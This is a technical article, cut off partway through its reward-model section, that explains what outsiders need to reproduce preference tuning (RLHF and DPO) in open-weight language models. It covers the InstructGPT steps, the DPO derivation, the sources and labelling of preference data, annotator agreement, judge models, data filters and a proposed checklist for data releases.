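# Reproducing preference tuning in open-weight language models: what documentation outsiders need

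## What preference tuning is, and what it means to reproduce it

Preference tuning is one of the last stages in making a chat model. A language model first learns to predict text from a very large corpus. This produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Lambert (2026), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, gives the example of the prompt "The president of the United States in 2006 was". The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B supplied the name and then went on to mention the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. Tülu 3 405B, a chat model trained from the same base, gave the name and the dates of office and stopped.

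All the training between those two models is called post-training. Preference tuning is the part that uses comparisons. People, or language models in their place, read two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. Training then makes preferred answers more likely and rejected answers less likely. The two best-known forms are reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimization (DPO).

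Many developers publish the weights of their chat models, the billions of trained numbers that make up each model, so that anyone with enough hardware can run them. Suppose an outsider downloads one and reads in the accompanying paper that preference tuning made it more helpful. The outsider can test the model's answers but can't compare them with those it gave before tuning, because the download includes only the tuned version. If the developer has also withheld the comparisons and settings used in the tuning, the outsider can't repeat it either.

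This situation is common. *Tulu 3* (2024), the paper behind the chat model above, says that new post-training techniques "are frequently not accompanied by open resources and recipes". Some questions can't be answered without those recipes. In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) cite studies that found ChatGPT models more politically biased after RLHF, and write that the exact cause remains unclear. They suspect the cause is how OpenAI chose its human evaluators, partly for agreement with its own researchers, but testing this would require training again with different evaluators.

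### The three steps of InstructGPT

Most accounts of preference tuning go back to InstructGPT, a set of models that OpenAI made from its language model GPT-3. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) described a three-step procedure that served as the template for several years.

1. **Supervised fine-tuning (SFT).** OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who wrote good answers to prompts. Some of the prompts came from customers of OpenAI's programming interface and the contractors made up the rest. GPT-3 then learned to imitate these answers, on about 13,000 prompts.
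2. **Reward model.** For each of about 33,000 prompts the contractors ranked between four and nine answers from the company's own models. A ranking of four answers contains 6 pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, so the number of comparisons far exceeds the number of prompts. From these pairs OpenAI trained a reward model, a network of 6 billion parameters that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number.
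3. **Reinforcement learning.** The fine-tuned model wrote answers to about 31,000 prompts that carried no human labels. The reward model scored them, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusted the weights so that high-scoring answers became more likely. The model under training is the policy. A frozen copy of its starting point, the reference model, serves to measure how far it has drifted.

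Developers can repeat the second and third steps, using new comparisons of the improved policy's answers. OpenAI did a little of this, but most of its comparisons were of answers from supervised models.

The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 in 85% (± 3) of direct comparisons. They even preferred the version with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3 with 175 billion. Reproducing such results requires getting small details right, including some that are easy to miss in the paper. Its main text describes supervised training for 16 epochs (passes through the data), followed by reinforcement learning from the SFT model. According to an appendix, reinforcement learning began from a different supervised model, which OpenAI had trained for 2 epochs with 10% pretraining text mixed in, and which also served as the reference. An outsider who read only the main text would start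 reinforcement learning from the wrong model and measure drift against the wrong reference.

In the same appendix, Ouyang and colleagues write that they started the reward model, "mostly for historical reasons", from a GPT-3 variant that OpenAI had first tuned on nine public datasets. They found similar results with other starting points, so the choice seems harmless, but an outsider could not have known that without their report.

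### From comparisons to a score

The step from human rankings to a numerical score rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a piece of statistics from 1952. It assumes that every answer has a hidden score and that the gap between two scores fixes how often people prefer one answer to the other:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are two answers, $r(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\succ$ means "wins against". The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. A score gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance of winning, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%.

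Nobody can observe the hidden scores, so the developer trains a reward model $r_\phi$, with parameters $\phi$, to approximate them. Training minimizes this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

$D$ is the set of preference pairs, $y_w$ is the preferred answer in a pair, $y_l$ is the rejected one, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the pairs, and $\log$ is the natural logarithm. The loss is close to 0 when the reward model scores the preferred answer far above the rejected one. It is 0.693 (the logarithm of 2) when the scores are equal, and it grows without limit as the rejected answer's score rises further above the preferred answer's.

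A reproduction can still go wrong when the loss and the data are known. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all their pairs into one pool, a single pass over the data made the reward model overfit. They fixed this by putting all the pairs from each ranking in the same training step.

### Reward minus a penalty

In the third step the policy $\pi_\theta$, with parameters $\theta$, should earn high scores without moving too far from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The usual objective is

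$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

Here $D$ supplies only the prompts. The policy gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$ with probability $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, and $y\sim\pi_\theta$ means that the policy generates the answers during training. $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of $\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ over the policy's own answers. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities, and it rises as the policy puts more probability on answers that the reference model would rarely generate.

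The number $\beta$ sets how heavily that drift is penalized. The penalty is necessary because a reward model is accurate only for answers like those in its training data, and a policy that drifts too far can score highly with bad text or end up giving one high-scoring answer to every prompt. For InstructGPT, $\beta$ was 0.02. Ouyang and colleagues also added a third term, the log-probability of ordinary pretraining text multiplied by a coefficient $\gamma$ of 27.8, because without it the model did worse on several public language tests.

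A value of $\beta$ means little by itself, because the best policy depends on the ratio of the reward model's scores to $\beta$. Doubling both $\beta$ and every score doesn't change the best policy. So if a developer reports a $\beta$ of 0.02 but keeps the reward model private, outsiders can't interpret that value because they don't know the scale of the scores.

### Direct preference optimization

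Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), found a way to skip the separate reward model. They started from a known result, that the objective above has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

The best policy $\pi^*$ takes the reference model's probabilities and multiplies each by a factor that grows with the reward. $Z(x)$ is the sum that makes the results add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

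$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

$Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer, which makes it far too expensive to compute. But the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, and two answers to the same prompt share the same $Z(x)$, so it cancels. Now put the policy under training in place of $\pi^*$, and write $h_\theta(x,y)$ for the log-ratio of policy to reference, that is, the logarithm of $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ divided by $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$. What remains is a loss that needs nothing except the pairs and two models:

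$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[h_\theta(x,y_w) - h_\theta(x,y_l)\big]\Big)\Big]$$

In the DPO paper's test on summaries of Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries beat the human-written ones about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO at its best setting. Those models had at most 6 billion parameters. DPO's popularity probably owes more to its convenience than to these results. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), a study of public preference datasets, credits its efficiency and simplicity, and Lambert estimates that it reaches "~80% or more of the final performance".

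DPO leaves no separate reward model to document, but it makes the reference model matter more. For dialogue, Rafailov and colleagues used a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic, with 170,000 conversations that each end in a pair of answers. The answers came from a large language model they could not identify, so they could not use it as the reference model, which would have been the natural choice. Instead, they trained Pythia-2.8B, a small public model, on the preferred answers only and used that. This was a sensible substitute, but naming the original model in the dataset's description could have spared them from guessing where the answers came from.

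Some rewards don't depend on preferences. For mathematics or code, a program can often check the final answer or run the tests, and *Tulu 3* named this method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Lambert describes a general shift of computing effort towards RLVR. Learned rewards are still used, though. The *Rufus-Air* (2026) recipe ends with reinforcement learning against a reward model, and its developers chose a publicly available one to keep that stage reproducible.

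### One pair at two settings

A single preference pair can show the effect of an unreported number. Suppose that partway through DPO training, the log-ratio of policy to reference is +2 for the preferred answer and −3 for the rejected one, a gap of 5. The policy is now about 7.4 times as likely as the reference model to produce the preferred answer, and about one twentieth as likely to produce the rejected one.

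With $\beta = 0.1$, the input to the logistic function is 0.5 and the loss is $-\log\sigma(0.5) \approx 0.474$. With $\beta = 0.01$, the input is 0.05 and the loss is $-\log\sigma(0.05) \approx 0.668$. Before training, when the policy and reference are identical, the loss is 0.693 at every value of $\beta$. Measured by the loss, the same policy has made real progress on this pair at 0.1 but hardly any at 0.01. To bring the loss down to 0.474 with $\beta = 0.01$, the gap between the log-ratios would have to grow from 5 to 50.

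The choice of $\beta$ also affects the size of the correction. The gradient of the DPO loss weights each pair by $\beta$ times $\sigma(-\beta \times \text{gap})$, which is about 0.038 at the larger setting and 0.0049 at the smaller, nearly eight times less. Some optimizers, including the one Rafailov and colleagues used, rescale gradients, which undoes part of this difference, but they don't change the point at which a pair counts as settled and stops changing the model's parameters.

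There is also no standard value that an outsider could safely assume. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summaries. At 0.5, the same pair would have a loss of only 0.079. They also tried a cruder method that raises the probability of preferred answers and lowers that of rejected ones, without the weighting. On the summary task, it produced long strings of the word "when".

### Open-weight and fully open models

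How much of this an outsider can see depends on the release. In *Puro-2B*, Luo, Cui and colleagues (2026) sort models into closed (available only through a hosted service), open-weight and open-recipe. Writing about pretraining, they note that developers of open-weight models generally withhold the exact data, the order of the samples and the complete training state. For preference tuning, the equivalents would be the preference pairs, the reward model, the code, the settings and the checkpoints between stages.

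An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, whatever else the developer publishes. A fully open model comes with its weights, training data, code, settings and intermediate checkpoints. Formal definitions of open-source AI use their own criteria. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes a fully open release that includes training and evaluation code, datasets, checkpoints and logs. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes its successor, which is also fully open.

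Even a fully open model is built partly on data and models that its developer did not make. *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (2026) traced the chat version of Olmo 3 back to 409 other datasets, models and similar artifacts, in chains up to eight steps long. That count is a minimum because it includes only what somebody documented. For an outsider, "repeating the training" can therefore mean starting from the published data or producing those data again from scratch, which is a much bigger job.

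### Rerun, replication and claim check

Researchers use the word "reproduce" in conflicting ways, so plainer terms are safer. According to *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-Driven Research* (2023), the Association for Computing Machinery calls results reproducible when a different team gets them with the same experimental setup, and replicable when the setup differs. A 2011 definition by the statistician Victoria Stodden, reprinted in *The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility* (2020), is nearly the reverse, reserving "replicability" for regenerating results from the authors' own code and data. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020) adds a separate word, "robust", for the same data under a different analysis.

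A **rerun** repeats the training with the original data, code, settings and starting checkpoint. For DPO, that means the file of pairs, the SFT checkpoint, the training code and every setting, including $\beta$. For RLHF, it also means the reward model and the prompts. *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-based Research* (2024) grades studies by whether they share a description alone, a description with code, a description with data, or all three. A rerun is possible only with all three. It also takes hardware. Lambert puts the full reinforcement-learning run for Olmo 3.1 at about 28 days on 224 graphics processors, or about 150,000 processor-hours. A successful rerun shows that the record is complete, but it repeats any bug in the original code.

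A **replication** rebuilds the data and the training from the published description and then compares results. *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?* (2024) uses "replicability" in a similar sense, to mean that another team writes its own code, perhaps uses different data, and gets qualitatively similar results. A replication doesn't need the original files, but the description must cover where the prompts came from, which models wrote the answers, who compared them and under what instructions, the order of the stages, and the settings. It must also include results to compare against and explain how the developer measured them. A successful replication is better evidence than a successful rerun, because the effect has appeared again with new data and new code. A failed replication is hard to interpret. One replication of reinforcement-learning results found that the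 random seed and the scale of the rewards significantly changed how large the improvements appeared, and a team that cannot match a published figure may have failed because of a similarly small detail.

A **claim check** tests one statement about the training or its effects without rebuilding the whole model. Its requirements depend on the statement. The figures in this table are invented.

| A developer's statement | What an outsider needs | Are the final weights enough? |
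|---|---|---|
| The model scores 70 on a public test | The weights, the prompt format, the sampling settings and the scoring method | Yes, if the developer gives the other details |
| Post-training raised the score by 10 points | The same, and the base model | No |
| Preference tuning raised the score by 10 points | The same, and the checkpoint from just before preference tuning | No |
| The reward model agrees with people on three pairs in four | The reward model and the test pairs | No |
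| People, and not a language model, marked the pairs | The pairs and the record of how the developer collected them | No |

### What the weights alone allow

An outsider who has only the final weights cannot rerun the tuning, because they have no data, or replicate it, because they have no description to follow. The mathematics of DPO gives a reason to doubt that they could work backwards from the weights to the recipe. Rafailov and colleagues proved that two reward functions lead to the same best policy if they differ only by an amount that depends only on the prompt. As noted earlier, doubling the scores and $\beta$ together also leaves the best policy unchanged. So even after perfect training, and even with the reference model in hand, the weights would fit many different rewards, and they certainly would not identify the people who marked the pairs.

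That leaves only some versions of the claim check. Rafailov and colleagues tried one in passing. They took a public model that others had tuned with PPO on the Anthropic dialogues and could not find a prompt or sampling temperature at which it did better than the base Pythia-2.8B model. They could establish this from the download alone, but not whether the training run had failed or the model needed a particular prompt format.

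Outsiders usually get stuck when they try to compare a model before and after preference tuning. As of December 2025, Qwen 3 32B, the open-weight model against which *Olmo 3* measures its own, had no public base model. Where a base model is available, comparing it with the chat model captures all of post-training, so a gain could come from supervised fine-tuning as easily as from preference tuning. The checkpoint from just before preference tuning would let outsiders separate the two. They could also compute the log-ratios in the DPO formula for any pair of answers and see which one the tuning had favoured, without access to the preference data. They would not need to know $\beta$, because it scales the gap between two answers without changing their order.

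## The preference data: prompts, answers, labels and the people or models behind them

A preference pair consists of a prompt, two answers and a label marking the better one. To make these pairs, someone has to choose the prompts, generate the answers, decide what "better" means and throw out pairs that look wrong, and the finished file shows little of that work. Outsiders can rerun the training with the file as it is, but to replicate the work they have to make all those choices again.

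Human comparisons are the hardest kind to trace. Lambert writes in *Preference Data* that, as of 2026, no open model comes with fully open human preference data and the methods behind them. Comparisons made by models are better documented, and one of the fullest records covers Olmo 3 Instruct, the chat version of the Allen Institute for AI's fully open model. Its preference set, Dolci Instruct DPO, has 259,922 prompts with one pair of answers each. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) divides the set into three parts.

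| Pairs | Who wrote the two answers | What decided the winner |
|---|---|---|
| About 125,000 | Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B | The larger model always wins |
| About 125,000 | Two of four models from a large pool | Scores from GPT-4.1 |
| 10,000, with several turns of conversation | GPT-4o and GPT-3.5, or the two Qwen3 models | The stronger model always wins |

The Qwen3 models are open-weight models from Alibaba, with 32 billion and 0.6 billion parameters, and the GPT models are closed models from OpenAI. In one pair from the middle row, the prompt is a question that someone typed into a chatbot.

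### The prompt

*Olmo 3* lists 23 sources of prompts for its preference data, with a count for each. WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, supplied 30,248 prompts. Other sources supplied 35,057 prompts with precise instructions to follow, 26,134 on science, 24,096 on Python algorithms and 22,303 from UltraFeedback, an older preference set.

These proportions can greatly affect results in ways that are hard to predict. The Olmo team trained a development model on a nearly uniform sample of 100,000 pairs, and it scored 68.5 on a coding test. Without the coding prompts, it scored 65.9. The score fell to 51.7 when coding prompts filled half of the sample, and to 38.6 when the team removed only a miscellaneous group of prompts. The team's explanation is that a prompt's subject doesn't determine how the two answers differ, so pairs about code need not teach coding. Swings this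 large may be partly noise, but an outsider who knew only that the developer had used "a diverse mix of prompts" could not have predicted them. The team assembled nine mixes by "expert intuition" and chose the final proportions by comparing their results, so outsiders can copy the counts but can't derive them.

### The answers

Four models answered the question. They came from a pool of 22, all named by the Olmo team, and exactly two had to come from a list of seven weaker models.

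The team added that rule after an update to an older procedure failed to improve results. The update used better answer models and a better judge, but the tuned model averaged 55.4 on the team's tests, compared with 55.5 with the previous generation's data. This was probably because most of the answers were now good, so the preferred and rejected ones differed little. Including weak models raised the average to 56.3, and always rejecting the worst of the four answers raised it to 57.4. An outsider who knew only that several strong models had answered each prompt would probably repeat the failure.

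Accounts of even this well-documented set differ slightly. Blank and colleagues describe the pool as 23 open-source models, while the Olmo team lists 22, including GPT-4.1, which is closed. Anyone planning to generate the answers on their own hardware would need to know which account is right.

The file should also identify the model that wrote each answer. When Blank and colleagues studied how a habit of the answer models passes into the tuned model, they could average that habit over the models whose answers won and lost in Olmo 3's judged pairs. They could not do this for Tülu 3, an earlier model from the same institute, because its data don't identify the answer models.

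The prompt in the file may not be the one used to generate each answer. Lambert describes a common way to make preference pairs for instruction following. The developer generates one answer to a prompt with a constraint, such as starting every sentence with the same letter, and another to the same prompt without it, then records both under the constrained prompt. Someone who used the constrained prompt for both answers would get two attempts at following the constraint and lose most of the contrast between them.

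Sampling settings affect the labels too. Temperature, for example, controls how random each word choice is. In OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), researchers agreed with one another only about 65% of the time when both summaries were high-temperature samples from a single tuned model. They agreed about 80% of the time when one summary came from a weaker supervised model and a person had written the other. A replicator who guesses the temperature wrong, or samples twice from one model where the developer used two, will get harder or easier comparisons and therefore a different number of doubtful labels.

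### When people choose

The contractors who ranked answers for InstructGPT had an onboarding process, detailed written instructions for each task and a shared chat room for questions. Their rankings amount to somewhere between 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons.

Ouyang and colleagues first asked the contractors labeling the training data to prioritize helpfulness to the user when the labeling criteria conflicted, but changed the instructions for the final evaluations to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. A replicator who had only the evaluation instructions would reject some answers that OpenAI's contractors had preferred when labeling the training data.

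Contractors who produced the training data agreed with one another 72.6% (± 1.5) of the time. A second group from the same vendors, who had not taken the screening test and produced no training data, agreed 77.3% (± 1.3) of the time. So screening does not seem to have produced the agreement, though the answers the two groups judged may have differed in difficulty.

An agreement rate of this kind is easy to misread. It doesn't mean that more than a quarter of the labels are wrong. Suppose that every pair is equally difficult and that each labeler independently picks the better answer with probability $p$. Two labelers agree when both are right or both are wrong. In the summarization project labelers agreed 72% of the time, so

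$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 = 0.72$$

and $p$ is about 0.83. One label in six would then favour the worse answer. If three people judge each pair and the majority wins, the result is right with probability $p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$, or about 0.92, and wrong labels drop to about one in thirteen. Researchers who made mistakes at the same rate would agree with that majority 78% of the time. The measured figure was 77%, up from 72% for single labels, so the simple model fits quite well. Real pairs vary in difficulty, of course. But a file with one vote per pair can contain about twice as many wrong labels as a file of majority votes, and the two look the same unless the developer records the votes.

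Labelers can disagree with researchers even when they have good instructions. For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), OpenAI researchers gave the data company Scale AI written instructions and about 100 example comparisons. When choosing the best of four texts, the researchers and Scale's labelers agreed 38% of the time on sentiment and 46% of the time on summaries, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. A replicator who uses the same instructions with a different workforce should expect different labels.

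Developers now commonly buy comparisons from vendors. Lambert describes a small contract as costing about $500,000, with weekly deliveries over about six weeks. The first batches are partly for calibration, and the developer usually discards more data from them than from later ones. Meta collected the data for Llama 2, its 2023 chat model, in 14 stages. Collecting in stages is meant to let later batches use answers from newer versions of the model. When they do, a replicator needs to know which batch each pair belongs to. The record should also include what annotators earn and whether they are paid by the hour or by the comparison, since being paid per comparison gives them a reason to hurry. A developer may know the vendor's price but neither of these details.

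Annotators often record how strongly they prefer an answer. A five-point scale runs from "A is much better" to "B is much better", with a tie in the middle. Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale, which doesn't allow ties. In that work, as in much other work, the developer reduced the ratings to a choice between A and B before training the reward model. Without the original ratings, outsiders can't tell a narrow preference from a strong one. If the scale allowed ties, outsiders also need to know whether the developer dropped the ties or assigned a winner.

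### When a model chooses

For the pair from WildChat, GPT-4.1 scored all four answers using the judge prompts from UltraFeedback. The highest-scoring answer became the preferred one and the lowest-scoring became the rejected one. To repeat this step, outsiders need the exact wording of the judge prompts, the dated version of GPT-4.1, its sampling settings and the rule for breaking ties.

Outsiders cannot safely substitute a newer judge model, since the Olmo team found in early experiments that GPT-4.1 worked better than GPT-5. The effects of a change in judging can also be hard to see in an average score. The Olmo team's modernized procedure did not raise the overall score, but the result on AlpacaEval, a test of chat answers, rose from 35.2 to 47.5, while the result on a reasoning test fell from 55.6 to 51.2. The team also used GPT-4.1 as the judge for AlpacaEval, so some of that gain may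 come from GPT-4.1 giving higher scores to a style it had already rewarded during labelling. The 2019 OpenAI researchers had seen the same problem with people, and called it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the labelers who had trained it.

GPT-4.1 is also available only as a hosted service, and OpenAI decides how long to keep each version online. Once it withdraws the version that made the labels, no outsider can repeat the labelling, however well the developer described it. Outsiders can still rerun the training with the labels already in the file, but a replication that makes new labels needs another judge, and that change may be why its results differ. The same problem affects the multi-turn pairs, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o wrote some of the answers.

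An open-weight judge avoids the problem because anyone can keep a copy. A developer who prefers a closed judge can limit the problem by publishing its scores for all four answers. Outsiders could then run a replacement on the same answers and measure how often it agrees with the original before relying on it.

### When model size decides

In the largest-against-smallest pairs, Qwen3-32B wrote the preferred answer and Qwen3-0.6B the rejected one. The labels rest on the assumption that the larger model usually does better; nobody compared the answers themselves. The method comes from *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025), which proposes that a model can improve by learning from the difference in quality between two answers (the "delta"), even if neither is as good as its own.

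Let $\mu(x,y)$ be the usefulness of answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The hypothesis is that for some natural pairs with $\mu(x,y_w) > \mu(x,y_l)$, preference tuning on the pair takes the model beyond $\mu(x,y_w)$, even though supervised fine-tuning on $y_w$ fails to improve the model or makes it worse because $y_w$ is no better than what the model can already do.

Geng and colleagues first tested this on the number of bold section headings in an answer. Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, a small model from Meta, averaged 5.9.

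| Training | Headings per answer afterwards |
|---|---|
| SFT on answers with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| DPO, 3 headings preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings preferred to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 headings in both answers | 6.1 |

After the second kind of training, the model turned nearly every word into a heading, although no preferred answer in its training data had more than three. It had learned to favor more headings and went beyond the range in the data. The same kind of extrapolation could help if the model had learned to favor more correct answers.

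A larger test used Tülu 3's own starting checkpoint and prompts. The official preference data for Tülu 3 rely on strong answer models and about $10,000 worth of labels from GPT-4o. Geng and colleagues replaced both with pairs of answers from Qwen 2.5 3B and Qwen 2.5 1.5B, always labelling the 3B answer as preferred. Training on these pairs raised the checkpoint's average over 11 tests from 57.2 to 63.4, compared with 63.0 for the official data. When they relabelled the same pairs with GPT-4o, it preferred the 3B answer in 80.5% of them, and training on its labels gave an average of 62.9. On a test of truthfulness, however, GPT-4o's labels gave 62.4 and the size-based labels gave 57.7.

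Geng and colleagues also prove a version of the result for a much simpler model, a linear classifier. Suppose that the unit vector $\theta^*$ is the perfect classifier, and that $\hat\theta_c$ and $\hat\theta_r$ are unit vectors for two imperfect teachers, the first better than the second. A teacher's accuracy depends only on its cosine with the perfect classifier, which is $\alpha_c$ for the better teacher and $\alpha_r$ for the worse. Training on the pair pushes the student towards one teacher and away from the other, roughly along $\hat\theta_c - \hat\theta_r$, and

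$$\langle \hat\theta_c - \hat\theta_r,\ \theta^* \rangle = \alpha_c - \alpha_r > 0$$

The push has a component in the right direction however poor both teachers are, but it also carries over some of their errors. Those errors do the most harm when they align with the student's own, which rarely happens when there are many dimensions. Training still has to stop before the student picks up too many of them. The proof doesn't cover language models, but it makes the experimental results easier to understand.

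The choice of models still matters. Geng and colleagues made 21 datasets, one for each pairing of seven Qwen 2.5 models. Results improved as the quality gap between the paired models widened to about 0.55 points on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then levelled off. Two pairings, in which the 72B model's answers were preferred to those of the 32B and 14B models, left the trained model worse than before.

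Size-based pairs are about as easy for outsiders to reproduce as preference data get, since they require the prompts, two downloadable models and the generation settings, but no annotators or judge. In the Olmo team's experiments, these pairs alone gave an average of 57.6, the improved GPT-judged pairs gave 57.4, and the two together gave 60.4. Both kinds contributed, so a replicator who skipped the closed judge would lose part of the effect. Size is also a crude label because it favours everything the larger model does differently, including habits nobody meant to teach.

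### The filters

Developers filter preference pairs before training on them. The Olmo team removed prompts that overlapped with its test questions. For all post-training data, it counted an example as overlapping if it contained at least half of a test question's eight-token sequences (a token is a word or part of one). For the reasoning version of Olmo 3, it removed preferred answers that mentioned another developer's model but left the rejected answers unfiltered, because a flawed rejected answer may provide a useful contrast. An outsider who filtered both sides, as would seem natural, would get a different dataset.

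Length has a larger effect, because larger models write longer answers and judges tend to prefer longer answers. Before filtering, the preferred answer was more than about 538 tokens longer than the rejected one in a fifth of the GPT-judged pairs, and more than about 564 tokens longer in a fifth of the size-based pairs. The Olmo team therefore limited the difference to 100 tokens in the chat and multi-turn parts of Dolci Instruct DPO. This made the model's answers much shorter and lowered its scores on some mathematics tests after DPO, but the model did better after reinforcement learning. A replicator who didn't know about the filter would get a wordier model that scored higher on those tests straight after DPO, and could easily mistake that for success.

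The developer also has to decide how many pairs to keep. The Olmo team found that scores on AlpacaEval and a logic test stopped improving at about 75,000 to 100,000 size-based pairs and could then get worse, while scores on a mathematics test were still improving. The team treated dataset size as a setting to tune.

### Five public datasets compared

Preference datasets are hard to compare from published results because each developer trains a different model with different settings. In *When Data is the Algorithm*, researchers at the Technical University of Munich and IBM kept the settings fixed and changed only the data. They applied DPO to eight models on each of five public datasets and measured the results on 14 tests. These are the averages for two of the models that had the same supervised fine-tuning.

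| Preference data | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.1 | 56.6 |
| Tülu 3 | 54.0 | 59.6 |
| ORPO (a general mix) | 52.1 | 58.5 |
| UltraFeedback | 51.4 | 58.4 |
| HelpSteer (human ratings) | 50.4 | 57.0 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | 50.2 | 58.1 |
| UltraMix (a selection from all five) | 56.0 | 62.1 |

The averages hide large trade-offs. Code-Preference-Pairs raised Llama's score on a coding test from 57.9 to 70.7 but lowered its score on a science reasoning test from 55.0 to 45.1. The comparison's settings are fair, but the study can't fully separate quality from quantity because Tülu 3's dataset is much larger than the others and shares many examples with UltraFeedback.

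The researchers also checked the labels with an independent reward model. In four of the five datasets, it scored the preferred answer higher in only 70–80% of pairs. Agreement was higher for Code-Preference-Pairs, perhaps because a missing feature or a syntax error is easy to spot. The 20–30% disagreement in the other four datasets is not a label error rate, since the reward model also makes mistakes and two human labelers disagree about as often. For HelpSteer, the score differences clustered near zero, which suggests that many of its pairs contain two answers of similar quality.

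The researchers used these checks to build UltraMix. The first version kept only pairs with well-written prompts and a preferred answer that the reward model also preferred. It barely beat Tülu 3's data on average and did worse on instruction following and code. The researchers then added 17,000 pairs on mathematics and code, followed by 3,000 information-seeking and reasoning pairs whose prompts were of only average quality. Those 3,000 made up less than 2% of the final 190,000, but the average score rose on all eight models when they were added. Nobody could have rebuilt the dataset if the paper had said only that the data was filtered for quality.

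### Answers from another model

The same preference dataset can affect models quite differently. Tülu 3's pairs produced gains ranging from 1.3 points for SmolLM2 1.7B to 4.3 for the smallest Olmo 2. The ORPO set raised the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 2 by 2.0 points and lowered SmolLM3 by 0.9. Fixed settings may suit some models better than others, but there is also reason to expect the data to cause such differences.

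DPO raises the probability of one text relative to another. If the model would never have written either, changing those probabilities only indirectly affects what it does write. The two texts may also differ in vocabulary and layout, in which case the model partly learns another model's mannerisms. Lambert therefore advises developers to collect comparisons on answers from the model they are training or a closely related one. Researchers call such data on-policy.

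Preference tuning can work with answers from another model, at least when the contrast between preferred and rejected answers is strong. In their work on delta learning, Geng and colleagues tuned a Llama-based model entirely on Qwen's answers and gained about six points. Two of their pairings, however, harmed the model. In both, the preferred and rejected answers came from models much stronger than the one being trained, and the probability of both kinds of answer fell during DPO. They suspect that the model was learning to avoid good behaviour, but leave open what else a useful contrast requires.

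Someone who applies published preference pairs to a different checkpoint is running a new experiment. If it doesn't reproduce the original result, the developer may still have described the pairs accurately.

### What a data release should contain

Some of these fields belong to each pair and others to the dataset as a whole.

| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| Prompt | Full text with any earlier turns, its source, and the version each answer model received |
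| Answers | Every candidate, including those that didn't make the final pair, with the exact model version and sampling settings for each |
| Label | Who or what chose, every individual vote or score, the strength of preference, ties, and the order in which the answers appeared |
| Annotators | How the developer selected them, dated instructions, form and level of pay, votes per pair, agreement rate and batch |
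| Judge model | Dated version, full prompt, settings, unedited output, and agreement with people on a sample |
| Filters | Code, thresholds and order of application, with the number of pairs each filter removed |
| Composition | Pairs per source, the sizes and mixes the developer tried, and the reason for the final choice |
| Target | The checkpoint that the developer tuned on these pairs |

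## The reward signal: reward models, judges and automatic graders

Two developers can train reward models on the same preference pairs and end up with different rewards. Any amount added to the scores of both answers to a prompt cancels out of the Bradley-Terry formula, as in the derivation of DPO. Suppose one reward model scores two answers 1.2 and 0.2, and another scores them 11.2 and 10.2. Both predict that the first answer wins with probability $\sigma(1)\approx 0.731$, and both have a loss of 0.313 on the pair. More comparisons wouldn't separate the two models, because every comparison is between answers to the same prompt. The shift can also vary from prompt to prompt, so subtracting one overall average doesn't remove it.

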